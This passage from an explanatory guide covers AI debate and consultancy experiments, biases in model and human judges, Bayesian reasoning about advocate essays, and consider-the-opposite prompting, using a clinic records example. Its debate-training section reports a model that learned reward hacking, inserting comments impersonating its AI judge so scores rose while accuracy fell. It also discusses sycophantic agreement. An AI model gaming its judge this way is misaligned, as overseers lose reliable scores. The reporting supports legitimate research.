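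| Participants | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Overall, debate did significantly better than consultancy. The advantage was also significant for participants with mainstream views, but not for skeptics (p = 0.2). Both groups improved by about seven points after a debate, so the results don't show that debate works only for people with mainstream views. The groups differed mainly in how they did under consultancy, and a test of whether debate's advantage depended on earlier beliefs was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

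The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, as in most consultancy experiments, which explains much of why it did poorly. Among mainstream participants who started out right and then met a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, only 39.5% were still right at the end. An ordinary assistant doesn't pick its side at random, so this kind of consultancy exaggerates what a user would gain by switching to debate. Elasky and colleagues avoided the problem by letting the consultant defend its own answer, and still found gains from debate in three pairings.

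In 225 sessions, the consultant happened to argue for what the participant already believed, much as a sycophantic model would. These sessions are the most informative about advice. Participants' accuracy rose from 60.0% to 61.3% in them, while debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. The agreeing consultant was of almost no help on average because it confirmed wrong beliefs as well as right ones.

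Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues tested debates without rebuttals. Their debates helped people judge checkable claims, but the opening statements alone might have done that.

### Training models with debate

Irving and colleagues designed debate to train AI systems rather than to advise users. The agents debate many times, and training reinforces the behavior that wins. Once trained, a system can answer without a debate. If the method works, users benefit from honesty that the model learned in earlier debates.

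Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model attempts tasks and learns from an AI judge's scores. The usual problem is reward hacking, where the model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

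In ordinary training, one player wrote solutions and the judge scored them. The player learned tricks, such as adding comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training. Its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. The larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak, because nobody can see when to stop training on tasks that have no answer key.

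The study also tested a rebuttal, in which the solver answered the critic before the judge decided. In preliminary experiments with the normal judge, the rebuttal did not help. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, the rebuttal raised accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge reached without one. This fits Elasky and colleagues' results, where the other side helped most when the judge could do little alone.

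Debate needed word limits even in training. Without them, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

None of this applies directly to a single decision, because one exchange doesn't change the model. During training, the prospect of a rebuttal can discourage false claims over thousands of debates, even if most rebuttals change nothing. But a rebuttal in a one-off consultation is useful only if the judge learns something about the decision from it. Elasky and colleagues make the same distinction and limit their finding about rebuttals to the moment of judging.

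### When a rebuttal round is worth its cost

Rebuttals make the manager's reading grow quickly as options are added. If each advocate writes one reply to all its rivals, n options produce 2n texts instead of n. If every advocate answers every rival separately, they write n(n − 1) replies, or 6 for three options and 20 for five. Longer exchanges also give a persuasive advocate more chances to sway the judge with style.

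For most decisions, it is better to start by checking the facts that the cases depend on, because rebuttals can't supply them. Rebuttals are also unlikely to help when the cases rely on the same facts but differ over which criterion matters most, because the manager already ranked the criteria in the brief.

A reply is more likely to be worthwhile when two cases contradict each other on a technical point that the manager can't assess alone. Suppose the advocate for the pilot claims that the two systems can exchange records through a common file format, while the advocate for switching says that a split would leave patients with two files. Either could be right, depending on which records the format covers. A reply that names the missing record types would give the manager something specific to ask the supplier. The judges that gained from a critic were the ones that checked, so the exchange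 is probably wasted if the manager wouldn't follow it up.

Before asking for a full round, the manager can try a single independent critique, which takes less work and is what Elasky and colleagues recommend for judging a single answer. For the clinic, the manager could open a new session with the brief and all three finished cases and ask: "For each case, name the factual claim most likely to be wrong and say how to check it. If you find no doubtful claim, say so." The last sentence leaves the critic free to agree, as the critics in the experiment were. A critic that must object will find something to object to, and extra review rounds in Song's experiments already produced more false alarms than real finds.

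If the critique leaves an important dispute open, a full round of replies is reasonable, provided that it treats the options alike:

1. Collect every opening before any advocate sees another's text.
2. Write down a provisional choice and the main reason for it.
3. Send all the cases to every advocate, with the same instructions and a limit of about 50 words.
4. Ask for replies to specific claims in the other cases, not for a second version of the advocate's own case.
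5. Read the replies together, and check any fact that would change the provisional choice.

This order keeps the openings independent, so a rebuttal round adds to isolated advocacy without replacing it. If the advocates reply at the same time, none of them gets the last word. Carro and colleagues structured their debates this way because earlier research had found that judges can favor whoever speaks second. The provisional choice lets the manager see whether the replies changed anything, which helps in deciding whether to run such rounds again.

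In the clinic example, the advocate for staying might reply that the figure of 100 minutes of daily waiting is based on an assumed 300 files a day. The manager can check this by counting the files. If there are only 60, the staff wait a combined 20 minutes a day, and the argument for switching is much weaker.

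## Judging the competing cases

The manager now has three short cases and has to choose between them. One of them could win because the manager read it first, or because it agrees with what the manager already thought. These steps make that less likely:

1. Before opening the cases, write down the favored option, how sure you are of it, and what would change your mind.
2. Have someone else put the cases into one document in a uniform format, with nothing to show which model, session or person wrote each.
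3. Check the factual claims and strike out any that fail.
4. Score each case from 0 to 10 on every criterion in the brief, with weights fixed beforehand.
5. Reverse the order of the cases and score them again without seeing the first scores.
6. Average the two sets of scores, look at where they disagree, and decide.

The evidence for these steps comes from separate experiments, mostly on debates, quiz questions and chatbot replies, so it only indirectly supports using them for a decision like the clinic's.

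### Recording the first view

People who already have an answer tend to read new material as support for it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this in people checking an AI system's answers. They had 106 freelancers answer 48 hard questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants gave a probability for every possible answer, then updated their probabilities after reading GPT-4's answer and again after about 20 minutes of online research. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it answered 75% of the questions correctly.

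The research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any one of the model's claims may have raised confidence in its conclusion. Participants answered 73% or 74% of questions correctly, depending on whether they also received suggestions about what to look up. Ten people who researched the same questions without any AI answer averaged 73%.

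Another experiment in the same paper is closer to isolated advocacy. In it, 192 people each answered four questions with a chatbot's help, and half of them first read an argument for each of the two possible answers. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall (73% against 69%). It did improve accuracy on questions where the model's own answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. It also made people less willing to follow the model, which was usually right, so their final probabilities were less accurate on average than those of people who had not read the arguments.

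Everyone in both experiments recorded a probability at the start, so the results can't show whether doing so reduces the bias. It does help the manager notice a change of mind and ask which fact caused it. The clinic's manager writes: "Switch, 70% sure. I would change my mind if it left all three sites without records for more than a day."

### Style, tone and authorship

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway people when both sides have the same evidence. For each of four detective stories with known culprits, they had one model accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques: anchoring the reader on early information, logical fallacies, jargon, or extra length. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose which suspect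 they thought was guilty.

The techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), enough to turn an even split among readers into about 59 to 41. Estimates for individual techniques ran from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own, so a judge can't learn from the study which one to watch for. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, which may have persuaded some readers on its merits.

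The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of ordinary writing, because the rewritten debates people read had already swayed at least one model. Before recruiting anyone, Liu and colleagues showed each rewritten debate to six model judges. They kept it only if at least one judge moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away, and they regenerated the rest.

Some readers resisted the manipulation. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. More careful readers may do better overall, so this doesn't prove that looking for physical evidence helps, but it is a reason to check the facts before scoring the cases.

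Model judges respond to style as well. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested 15 model judges on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Seven were ordinary language models, two from 2024 and five from 2026. The other eight were typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The researchers changed one feature of a prompt at a time and measured how often a judge's choice changed, then subtracted how often it changed when the framing stayed the same.

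Emotional tone had the largest effect on the typed models. When the better answer had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model picked it only 42% of the time, down from 99%. The 2026 language models had a similar weakness. Part of the effect may be legitimate, because a model wrote the emotional versions and may have made them less clear. The clinic's advocates should still all write in the same plain tone, because a judge could mark down a strong case for sounding alarmed.

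Hiding authorship seems to matter less for current language models. Three of the typed models favored an answer labeled as written by a well-known model, and five favored one that most people supposedly preferred. None of the 2026 language models showed either bias at the study's threshold of at least five wrong reactions per 100 prompts beyond chance. Blind labels are still worth using when two models each wrote all the cases or a colleague wrote one, because the manager may trust one author more. The judge will always know what each case argues for, because the option's name has to stay in the text.

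### Swapping the order

In an extension of their April 2026 study of split appeal cases, Suttle and Lillis tested whether the order of the arguments affected the verdict. They took every trial that had matched GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o as advocates and ran it again with the two parties in reverse order. Depending on the judge, between 11% and 58% of verdicts changed. These are five of the 20 set-ups:

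| Judge | Verdicts that changed | Wins for the party placed first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18.1% | 43.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% |

Checking whether a judge favors one position on average isn't enough, as the last column shows. GPT-5-nano chose the first party about half the time, yet more than half its verdicts changed when the order did. Some verdicts would have changed if the judge had simply been run again in the same order, though usually far fewer. Without any arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common verdict 97% of the time, so two runs would disagree in at most about 6% of cases.

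In the main experiment, the advocates' skill affected GPT-5-nano's verdicts less than any other judge's. Yet when GPT-5-nano had decided a case alone and then received the facts again with a single argument for the other side, it changed its verdict 82% of the time. Suttle and Lillis conclude that judges like this one may resist the better advocate because they can't tell which argument is better.

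Lukassen and colleagues found much smaller order effects in newer models. Swapping the two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond noise for the five language models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for the two from 2024. All eight typed decision models were still biased, by up to 24 in 100, although every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. The answers in this test were easier to tell apart than the sides in Suttle and Lillis's cases, on which experienced judges had disagreed. Across most of the tests, cues changed 30% of the verdicts that typed models had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. Order may therefore still matter in close decisions, which people are most likely to bring to advocates.

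With two options, averaging the scores from both orders cancels any fixed advantage of going first, because each case goes first once. Lukassen and colleagues found that this changed the typed models' accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points and doubled the cost. With three options, reversing the order leaves the middle case in the middle. If that case is close to winning, the manager can instead use three orders (ABC, BCA and CAB), which put each case in each place once.

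People may also need to have the order of the cases swapped. In the detective debates, 63% of readers were right when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But Liu and colleagues used only four stories and didn't vary the speaking order within a story, so the two stories in which the accuser spoke second may just have been harder.

### Keeping the first scores out of sight

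The second round of scoring needs a new session, because a model that sees an earlier score tends to move toward it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also said that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which was actually a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Because this prompt also gave the attempt number, the earlier score may not have caused the whole drop.

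Earlier mistakes can persist in the same way. In one test, GPT-4.1 rechecked messages that another model had classified wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when the earlier label was hidden and 11.3% when it was shown.

Telling the judge to disregard earlier scores does not work reliably. It prevented the loss of accuracy in one classification test but did not reduce the drop in a scoring test. Asking for step-by-step analysis made that drop larger. Leaving the earlier scores out is simpler and certain to work. A human judge can put the first score sheet away and do the second round the next day.

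### Two good essays are not a tie

False balance means treating two options as equally likely because each has an equally good case. Isolated-session advocacy makes this mistake easier to make, since it produces a case for every option, including bad ones.

Suppose the clinic's records system stopped working, and the manager wants to know whether the cause was a failed disk or a software bug. The log contains a disk error, so the manager is 95% sure it was the disk. One advocate argues for the disk and another for the software. Both essays are clear and confident, and after reading them the manager feels it could be either.

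Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what is wrong with that feeling. For two possible causes,

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | disk) / P(evidence | software),

where P(evidence | disk) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the disk was at fault. The manager starts at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1 for the disk. The first piece of evidence is that the second advocate blames the software. It would have done so whatever the cause, because those were its instructions. Both probabilities are therefore 1, their ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 19 to 1.

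By contrast, if a technician who is free to choose either side and is right 80% of the time blames the software, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8. The odds fall to 19 to 4, so the manager should be about 83% sure that the disk is at fault.

The quality of the essays is almost no evidence of which side is right. Suppose the model writes a convincing essay 95% of the time when its side is right and 90% of the time when its side is wrong. The chance that both essays are convincing is then 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, whether the disk or the software failed. After reading two convincing essays, the manager should therefore still put the probability of a disk failure at 95%. A manager who drifts to 50% has treated two convincing essays as 19 times more likely after a software fault than after a disk failure.

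The manager should base any change of mind on claims that can be checked. Suppose the software advocate says the vendor has published a warning about a bug that halts this version of the system, and the manager finds the warning on the vendor's site. If such a warning would exist 60% of the time when the software was at fault and 20% of the time when it wasn't, the odds that the disk was at fault become 19 to 3, or 86%. The advocate also points out that the system stopped two minutes before the disk error, and the log confirms it. If that sequence is ten times more likely with a software fault, the odds become 19 to 30, and the probability that the disk was at fault falls to 39%.

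The manager has now changed sides, and a colleague could check the reasons. The numbers are guesses, and multiplying the ratios assumes that neither finding makes the other more likely once the cause is known. But even with rough guesses, the manager can distinguish a fact that should change the odds tenfold from an essay that shouldn't change them.

An advocate selects facts that favor its side, so weak ones deserve less weight than they seem to. Suppose a log has 20 irrelevant entries, each with an independent 5% chance of looking suspicious. An advocate that reads them all will find at least one suspicious entry 64% of the time, even if its side is wrong. Because the advocate is looking for favorable facts, its failure to find a solid one is evidence against its side. If it would find a solid fact 90% of the time when its side is right and 30% of the time when its side is wrong, then finding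 none has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.7, which divides the odds that its side is right by seven.

Repeating a fact doesn't make it stronger evidence. The manager started at 95% because of the disk error, so the disk advocate can't use it to push the figure higher. If the manager's 95% judgments are right only 80% of the time, the remedy is to start at 80%, rather than hope that a persuasive essay will correct the overconfidence by the right amount.

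An argument that adds no facts can still matter if it exposes a mistake in the manager's reasoning, such as a misread time in the log. The manager can check for such a mistake too.

### A person, a model or a panel

The manager is the obvious judge, since only they can decide how much a slow system matters compared with a risky move, and they will have to live with the result. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, people also gained more from debates than most model judges did. However, people can be unreliable at judging which case is stronger. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge, and the graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than chance. Scoring against written criteria at least ensures that two people answer the same question.

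A new model session has no stake in the result and can quickly score the cases in several orders. It is weaker on questions of value. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five older models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. The models often stayed neutral when they answered directly, but they were less neutral in all seven categories of question when they compared an essay for each side, even though they could declare a tie. On matters of taste, the share of neutral verdicts fell by 72 to 96 percentage points.

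In debates on the same questions, the number of ties depended mostly on which model judged and hardly at all on which models argued. Claude 3.5 Haiku called a tie in 8% to 11% of debates, and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%. A model's firm verdict on a question of taste may therefore reflect the model more than the cases.

A manager who disagrees with a model judge shouldn't argue with it in the same session. When Suttle and Lillis put an opposing argument in a new prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its original verdict in 11% of trials. When the same kind of argument came as a user's reply to that verdict, the model changed its verdict in 55%. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern, departing from its original verdict in 17% of trials with a new prompt and 11% with a reply. If the model has overlooked a fact, the manager can add it to the brief and start again with a new judge.

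A panel of models reduces random variation but does less to reduce shared biases. Lukassen and colleagues found that largely the same prompts tripped up typed decision models and the 2026 language models, with a correlation of 0.95. For an important decision, a second person who scores the cases separately is probably more useful than another model. If the two people disagree, they should look for the criterion they disagree on before averaging their scores.

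For the clinic, it makes sense to let new model sessions do the scoring and leave the decision to the manager.

### The clinic's decision

The manager checks the doubtful claims first:

- Staff open about 240 files a day, so they wait a combined 80 minutes.
- The new system took five seconds to open a file in a timed demonstration.
- The current system was down for eight hours last year.
- The new system is down for about an hour a year at similar clinics, according to the supplier.
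- Moving one site means a working day of eight hours without records, while moving all three together means two such days at every site.
- The two systems can exchange records overnight.
- Switching costs slightly more than staying over three years.

These answers change the facts, so the manager adds them to the brief and has three new sessions write the cases again. The brief ranks the criteria, and the manager gives them weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 before reading anything. A colleague removes any sign of which session wrote which case. One new session scores the cases with Stay first and Pilot last, and another scores them in the reverse order. The scores below are invented to show the method. In each pair, the first number comes from the order with Stay first.

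| Criterion and weight | Stay | Switch | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted access (4) | 8, 6 | 5, 5 | 7, 8 |
| Staff time (3) | 3, 3 | 8, 7 | 5, 5 |
| Cost over three years (2) | 7, 7 | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |
| Ease of going back (1) | 10, 10 | 2, 2 | 8, 8 |
| Weighted total out of 100 | 65, 57 | 56, 53 | 63, 67 |
| Average | 61 | 54.5 | 65 |

Between staying and the pilot, the option the judge reads first wins. The pilot averages four points more than staying, but changing only the order shifts the total for staying by eight points. Switching comes last in both orders, so the manager can drop it without worrying that the judge read it in the middle.

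The choice between the other two depends on access, the only criterion on which their scores changed, and the manager can work that out from the facts. If the current system performs as it did last year, staying means eight hours without records at each of three sites, or 24 site-hours. The pilot means eight site-hours for the move at one site, 16 at the other two, and about one for the new system, or about 25 in total. The two options are practically equal on access, and giving both a 7 puts the pilot ahead by 63 to 61, which is still too close to decide between them. The next criterion in the brief is staff time, where the pilot is better because it would save one site about 20 minutes a day.

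The pilot's advocate also argued that a trial would show how the supplier works in practice. The manager gives this argument no points, because learning about the supplier wasn't among the criteria in the brief.

The manager chooses the pilot and writes the reason for rejecting the switch next to "Switch, 70% sure". Moving all three sites together would leave the whole clinic without records for two working days.

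## Asking a model to consider the opposite

The clinic's decision took eight model sessions, six to write the cases and two to score them. Most decisions don't justify that much work. Consider-the-opposite, a method psychologists first tried on people, takes less work and fits in one conversation. The model answers a question, the user asks why the answer may be wrong, and the model answers again.

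### The experiments with people

In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave two studies to students who either supported or opposed the death penalty. One study suggested that executions deter murder, and the other suggested that they don't. Without further instructions, students on each side thought better of the study that agreed with them and became more convinced of their original view. Telling students to be as fair and unbiased as possible did little to change this. The bias shrank more when students were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated the same study the same way if its results had favored the other side. In a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, considering the opposite also corrected more bias than an instruction to be fair.

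A plausible reason is that people who already think they are being fair don't know what to do differently when someone tells them to be fair. Imagining the opposite result gives them a specific comparison to make.

In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tested the method on anchoring, the pull of a number on later estimates. They asked German car experts to value a used car after suggesting a price of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. Experts who heard the higher price gave higher estimates. The difference was smaller, though still present, when the experts first had to give reasons against the suggested price. The proposed explanation is that thinking about a high price brings to mind facts that fit it, such as a well-kept interior, and that listing objections also brings to mind facts that don't.

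Asking for many objections can make a bias worse. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that asking people for ten ways events could have turned out differently increased their hindsight bias, the feeling that an outcome was predictable all along. The researchers' explanation is that people struggled to think of ten and took the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome had been likely. A model can easily produce ten objections, but the person reading them still has to work out which ones matter.

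### Averaging two estimates

In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009), people estimated the dates of historical events. They then assumed that their first estimate was wrong, thought of reasons why, considered whether it was too early or too late, and made a second estimate. The researchers averaged the two estimates instead of replacing the first with the second. Averaging reduced the error by about 4%, compared with well under 1% when people simply guessed again. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) describes this as a roughly order-of-magnitude improvement, but the ratio is that large mainly because guessing again barely reduced the error. White and Antonakis disputed Herzog and Hertwig's calculation in a 2013 commentary, and Herzog and Hertwig defended it.

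The second estimate doesn't have to be better than the first to be useful. Suppose the first estimate is too high by e, and the error of the second is f, which is negative if the second is too low. The error of the average is (e + f)/2. The average is closer to the truth than the first estimate whenever

−3e < f < e.

For example, the clinic's advocate for switching assumed that staff open 300 files a day, but the manager counted 240. Averaging 300 with any second estimate between 60 and 300 would have given a figure closer to the manager's count. A second estimate of 120 is off by 120 files, twice the error of the first, but the average of the two is 210, which is off by 30.

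Averaging works for quantities and probabilities, but not for choices such as "switch" or "stay". In the usual version for models, the second answer therefore replaces the first, and any accuracy in the first is lost if the model revises badly. A user who wants a number can avoid this by asking for an estimate, then for another that assumes the first was wrong, and averaging the two. The experiments on models below all tested replacement or a single answer, so it is unknown whether averaging would help a model as much as it helps people.

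### What "could you be wrong?" brings out

Hills argues that the method should suit language models because their training data describes their own typical mistakes, but their first answers tend to be short and conventional. Once the first answer is part of the conversation, a follow-up question can draw on the rest of what the model learned in training. Hills tried this in July 2025 by asking ChatGPT-4o "could you be wrong?" after it gave answers with known faults.

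In one example, ChatGPT had to assign each of 14 words to Sara or John. It gave Sara "home", "children" and the other family words, and gave John "management", "salary" and the other work words. After the follow-up, it said that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list. In another example, it answered a multiple-choice question about a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ that other researchers had invented to test whether models admit ignorance. It pointed out that the disorder appeared to be fictional only after the follow-up.

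The third example is closest to ordinary advice. Hills asked about the "too much choice" effect, the popular idea that people choose less often, or are less satisfied, when they have more options. ChatGPT explained the effect, gave the evidence for it and suggested ways to avoid it. It left out the dispute over whether the effect exists, including a meta-analysis of 50 experiments that found an average effect close to zero. ChatGPT brought up the dispute as soon as Hills asked, "Could you be wrong?"

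Hills ran each example more than ten times with similar results and found comparable behavior in Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. But these demonstrations don't measure accuracy. Every example started from an answer Hills knew to be faulty or incomplete. ChatGPT might also have said "Yes, I could be wrong" about a correct answer, and a user who doesn't already know the truth needs to tell the two cases apart. The first prompt in the Sara and John example also forbade any additional text, so the model couldn't mention the stereotype in its first answer.

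The examples do show that the follow-up can produce relevant information missing from the first answer. This helps when the user can check the information. The user who learns of the meta-analysis can look it up, and it doesn't matter whether the model would have raised doubts about anything else it was asked.

### Restating the question in the opposite frame

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, built a longer procedure that deals directly with wording. It has four steps, each a separate call to the model:

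1. The model answers the original question.
2. It replaces the question's evaluative phrase with its opposite and leaves everything else unchanged.
3. It reads both versions and writes a one-paragraph guideline for answering them consistently.
4. It checks its first answer against the guideline and revises the answer if necessary.

Most of the tests used BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes. In one question, everyone has left a party except Barbara and Richard. The positive version asks who was acting calmly and reasonably, and the negative version asks who was acting irrationally. The possible answers are Richard, Barbara and "undetermined". Since the story doesn't say how either of them behaved, "undetermined" is the correct answer to both. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, answered "Richard" to the positive version and "undetermined" to the negative one.

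The study's bias score measures how far a model's wrong answers follow stereotypes, on a scale from −100 to 100. Framing disparity is the score under positive wording minus the score under negative wording. Across eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, DeFrame reduced the size of this disparity by 92% on average and the bias score by 93%.

To find out which steps mattered, Lim and colleagues added them one at a time. These are the sizes of the framing disparity for Llama-3.1-8B on three groups of questions:

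| Steps used | Disability | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Revision | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Revision and guideline | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Revision, guideline and opposite frame | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Restating the question made a clear difference for disability but hardly any for gender or race. For disability and race, most of the reduction came from simply having the model check its answer for bias. The table fits Lim and colleagues' conclusion that only the full procedure reduces the disparity consistently, but the opposite frame contributes less than the method's name suggests.

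There are good reasons to doubt that a 92% reduction would carry over to advice. The researchers used only BBQ questions that lack the information needed for an answer, so "unknown" was always correct. The instructions for writing the guideline name "cannot determine" and "unknown" as the safe answers when evidence is insufficient. The bias score is multiplied by the share of wrong answers, so a model that always replied "unknown" would score zero under both wordings without helping anyone decide.

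Framing disparity is also different from a flip rate. In another test, Lim and colleagues asked models for yes/no decisions about people, such as whether an insurer should approve a claim or, in the opposite frame, reject it. They compared how the models treated different groups under each wording. A model that said yes to both questions for everyone would contradict itself on every claim, but its framing disparity would be zero because it treated men and women alike.

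The results on these yes/no decisions were weaker as well. The average size of the disparity between women and men fell by about 55% across the eight models, but about nine tenths of that drop came from Qwen2.5-7B, and the disparity grew in three models. These decisions are closer to everyday advice than the stereotype questions are, so they are a better guide to what a manager could expect.

### Telling a model to be fair or independent

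Many prompts meant to remove bias from a model's answers resemble the instruction that did little for Lord, Lepper and Preston's students. One such prompt, in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues, 2024), reads "Be mindful to not be biased by cognitive bias." The paper compares it with a method called self-help, in which the model rewrites a prompt to remove whatever might bias the reader, and reports that self-help works well. Self-help is closer to writing a neutral brief than to considering the opposite, and like a neutral brief, it can leave out something useful. In the paper's example, someone choosing a student for a research lab has previously worked with Student A, and the rewrite removes that fact. The prompt doesn't include whether the experience was good or bad, so little is lost, but a person making a real decision would know, and removing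 the fact could then lose useful information.

An instruction to be fair can make a model less accurate. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. On questions of judgment, telling the models to think carefully, use only objective facts and expected outcomes, and evaluate every option fairly lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A different instruction, used for questions about social stereotypes, raised accuracy by 5.9 points.

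Results varied widely around the average for judgment. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points on framing effects but fell by 21 points on hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to rewards that come soon, and by 16.6 points on mental accounting, the tendency to treat money differently depending on its source or intended use. For a manager comparing moving costs this year with savings later, an instruction to be objective might therefore reduce framing effects but worsen hyperbolic discounting.

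For the judgment questions, "accuracy" is the share of cases in which the model gave the same answer with a biasing detail as without it. A lower score therefore shows that answers were less stable, not that they were further from the truth. The study's largest improvement, 40.5 points on a measure of how little the choices depended on position, came when the researchers told models that answer options were in random order. They also shuffled the options in that condition, so the shuffling may account for some or all of the improvement.

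Telling a model to be independent reduces its agreement with the user. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, August 2026) tested nine open models on the same situations with eight different cues. One set of situations consisted of statements that rest on an unsupported assumption, such as a claim to know why someone isn't replying to messages. Another came from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and included only posts where other users had judged that the poster was.

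In a follow-up check on some of these items, the researchers added the line "Please make your own independent judgment rather than following my perspective." This lowered the rate of agreement by 19.6 percentage points for the statements but only 4.2 points for the forum posts. Two rewordings lowered it by an average of 18.2 and 2.9 points, respectively. Asking for reassurance had a larger effect in the other direction, raising agreement by 22.4 points for the statements and 15.3 points for the forum posts. An instruction to be independent may therefore not be enough when the user has also made it clear which answer would be comforting.

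A line suggesting the opposite view, "Some people think I may be wrong about this", also tended to reduce agreement. But the line contains no argument, so a model that changes its answer because of it may just be deferring to "some people" instead of the user. The line is also a remark about the user, whereas considering the opposite requires the model to give reasons. *SyPS* measured whether models agreed, so a model that disagreed with every statement would have had the best possible score on that set.

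The prompts in all three studies are closer to the advice to be fair than to the exercise that worked for the students. A closer version of that exercise would be: "If this figure had favored the other option, would you have given it the same weight?" Applied to the supplier's record of finishing 80% of migrations on time, this question might lead the model to consider how many migrations the figure covers, as it might have done if the figure had been 20%.

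### Asking a model to rethink a number

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested prompts that ask a model to look at its answer again. They wrote 100 questions. For 60 of them, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, then estimated the answer. One of these asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. The other 40 included an irrelevant number, such as the result of a slot machine. They counted a question as anchored if the number shifted the model's estimates by a statistically significant and fairly large amount over 100 tries.

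| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B: questions anchored | Qwen2.5-7B: questions anchored |
|---|---|---|
| No extra prompt | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Instruction to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| "Please rethink the above answer and give a more accurate answer" | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Instruction to set independent criteria, then rethink | 24.7% | 40.8% |

A plain request to rethink made anchoring slightly more common in both models. The increase for Llama was about four questions, so it could be chance, but neither model showed any sign that the request helped. A request to rethink doesn't specify what to consider, and it leaves both the first estimate and the anchor in the conversation.

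The last prompt, which was the most useful, asked the model how it would judge the question if it had no reference value. On the higher-or-lower questions, the share anchored fell from 38.3% to 19.0% for Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% for Qwen. But when the numbers were irrelevant to the question, the share rose from 29.0% to 33.3% for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen. None of these prompts asked for reasons against the number, the approach that had helped the car experts.

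The two models in this comparison are small. Without any extra prompt, GPT-4o was anchored on 27.3% of questions, and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B were anchored on 25% and 22%. Models that reason before answering may already do some of what the extra prompt is meant to make them do.

### Caveats that change nothing

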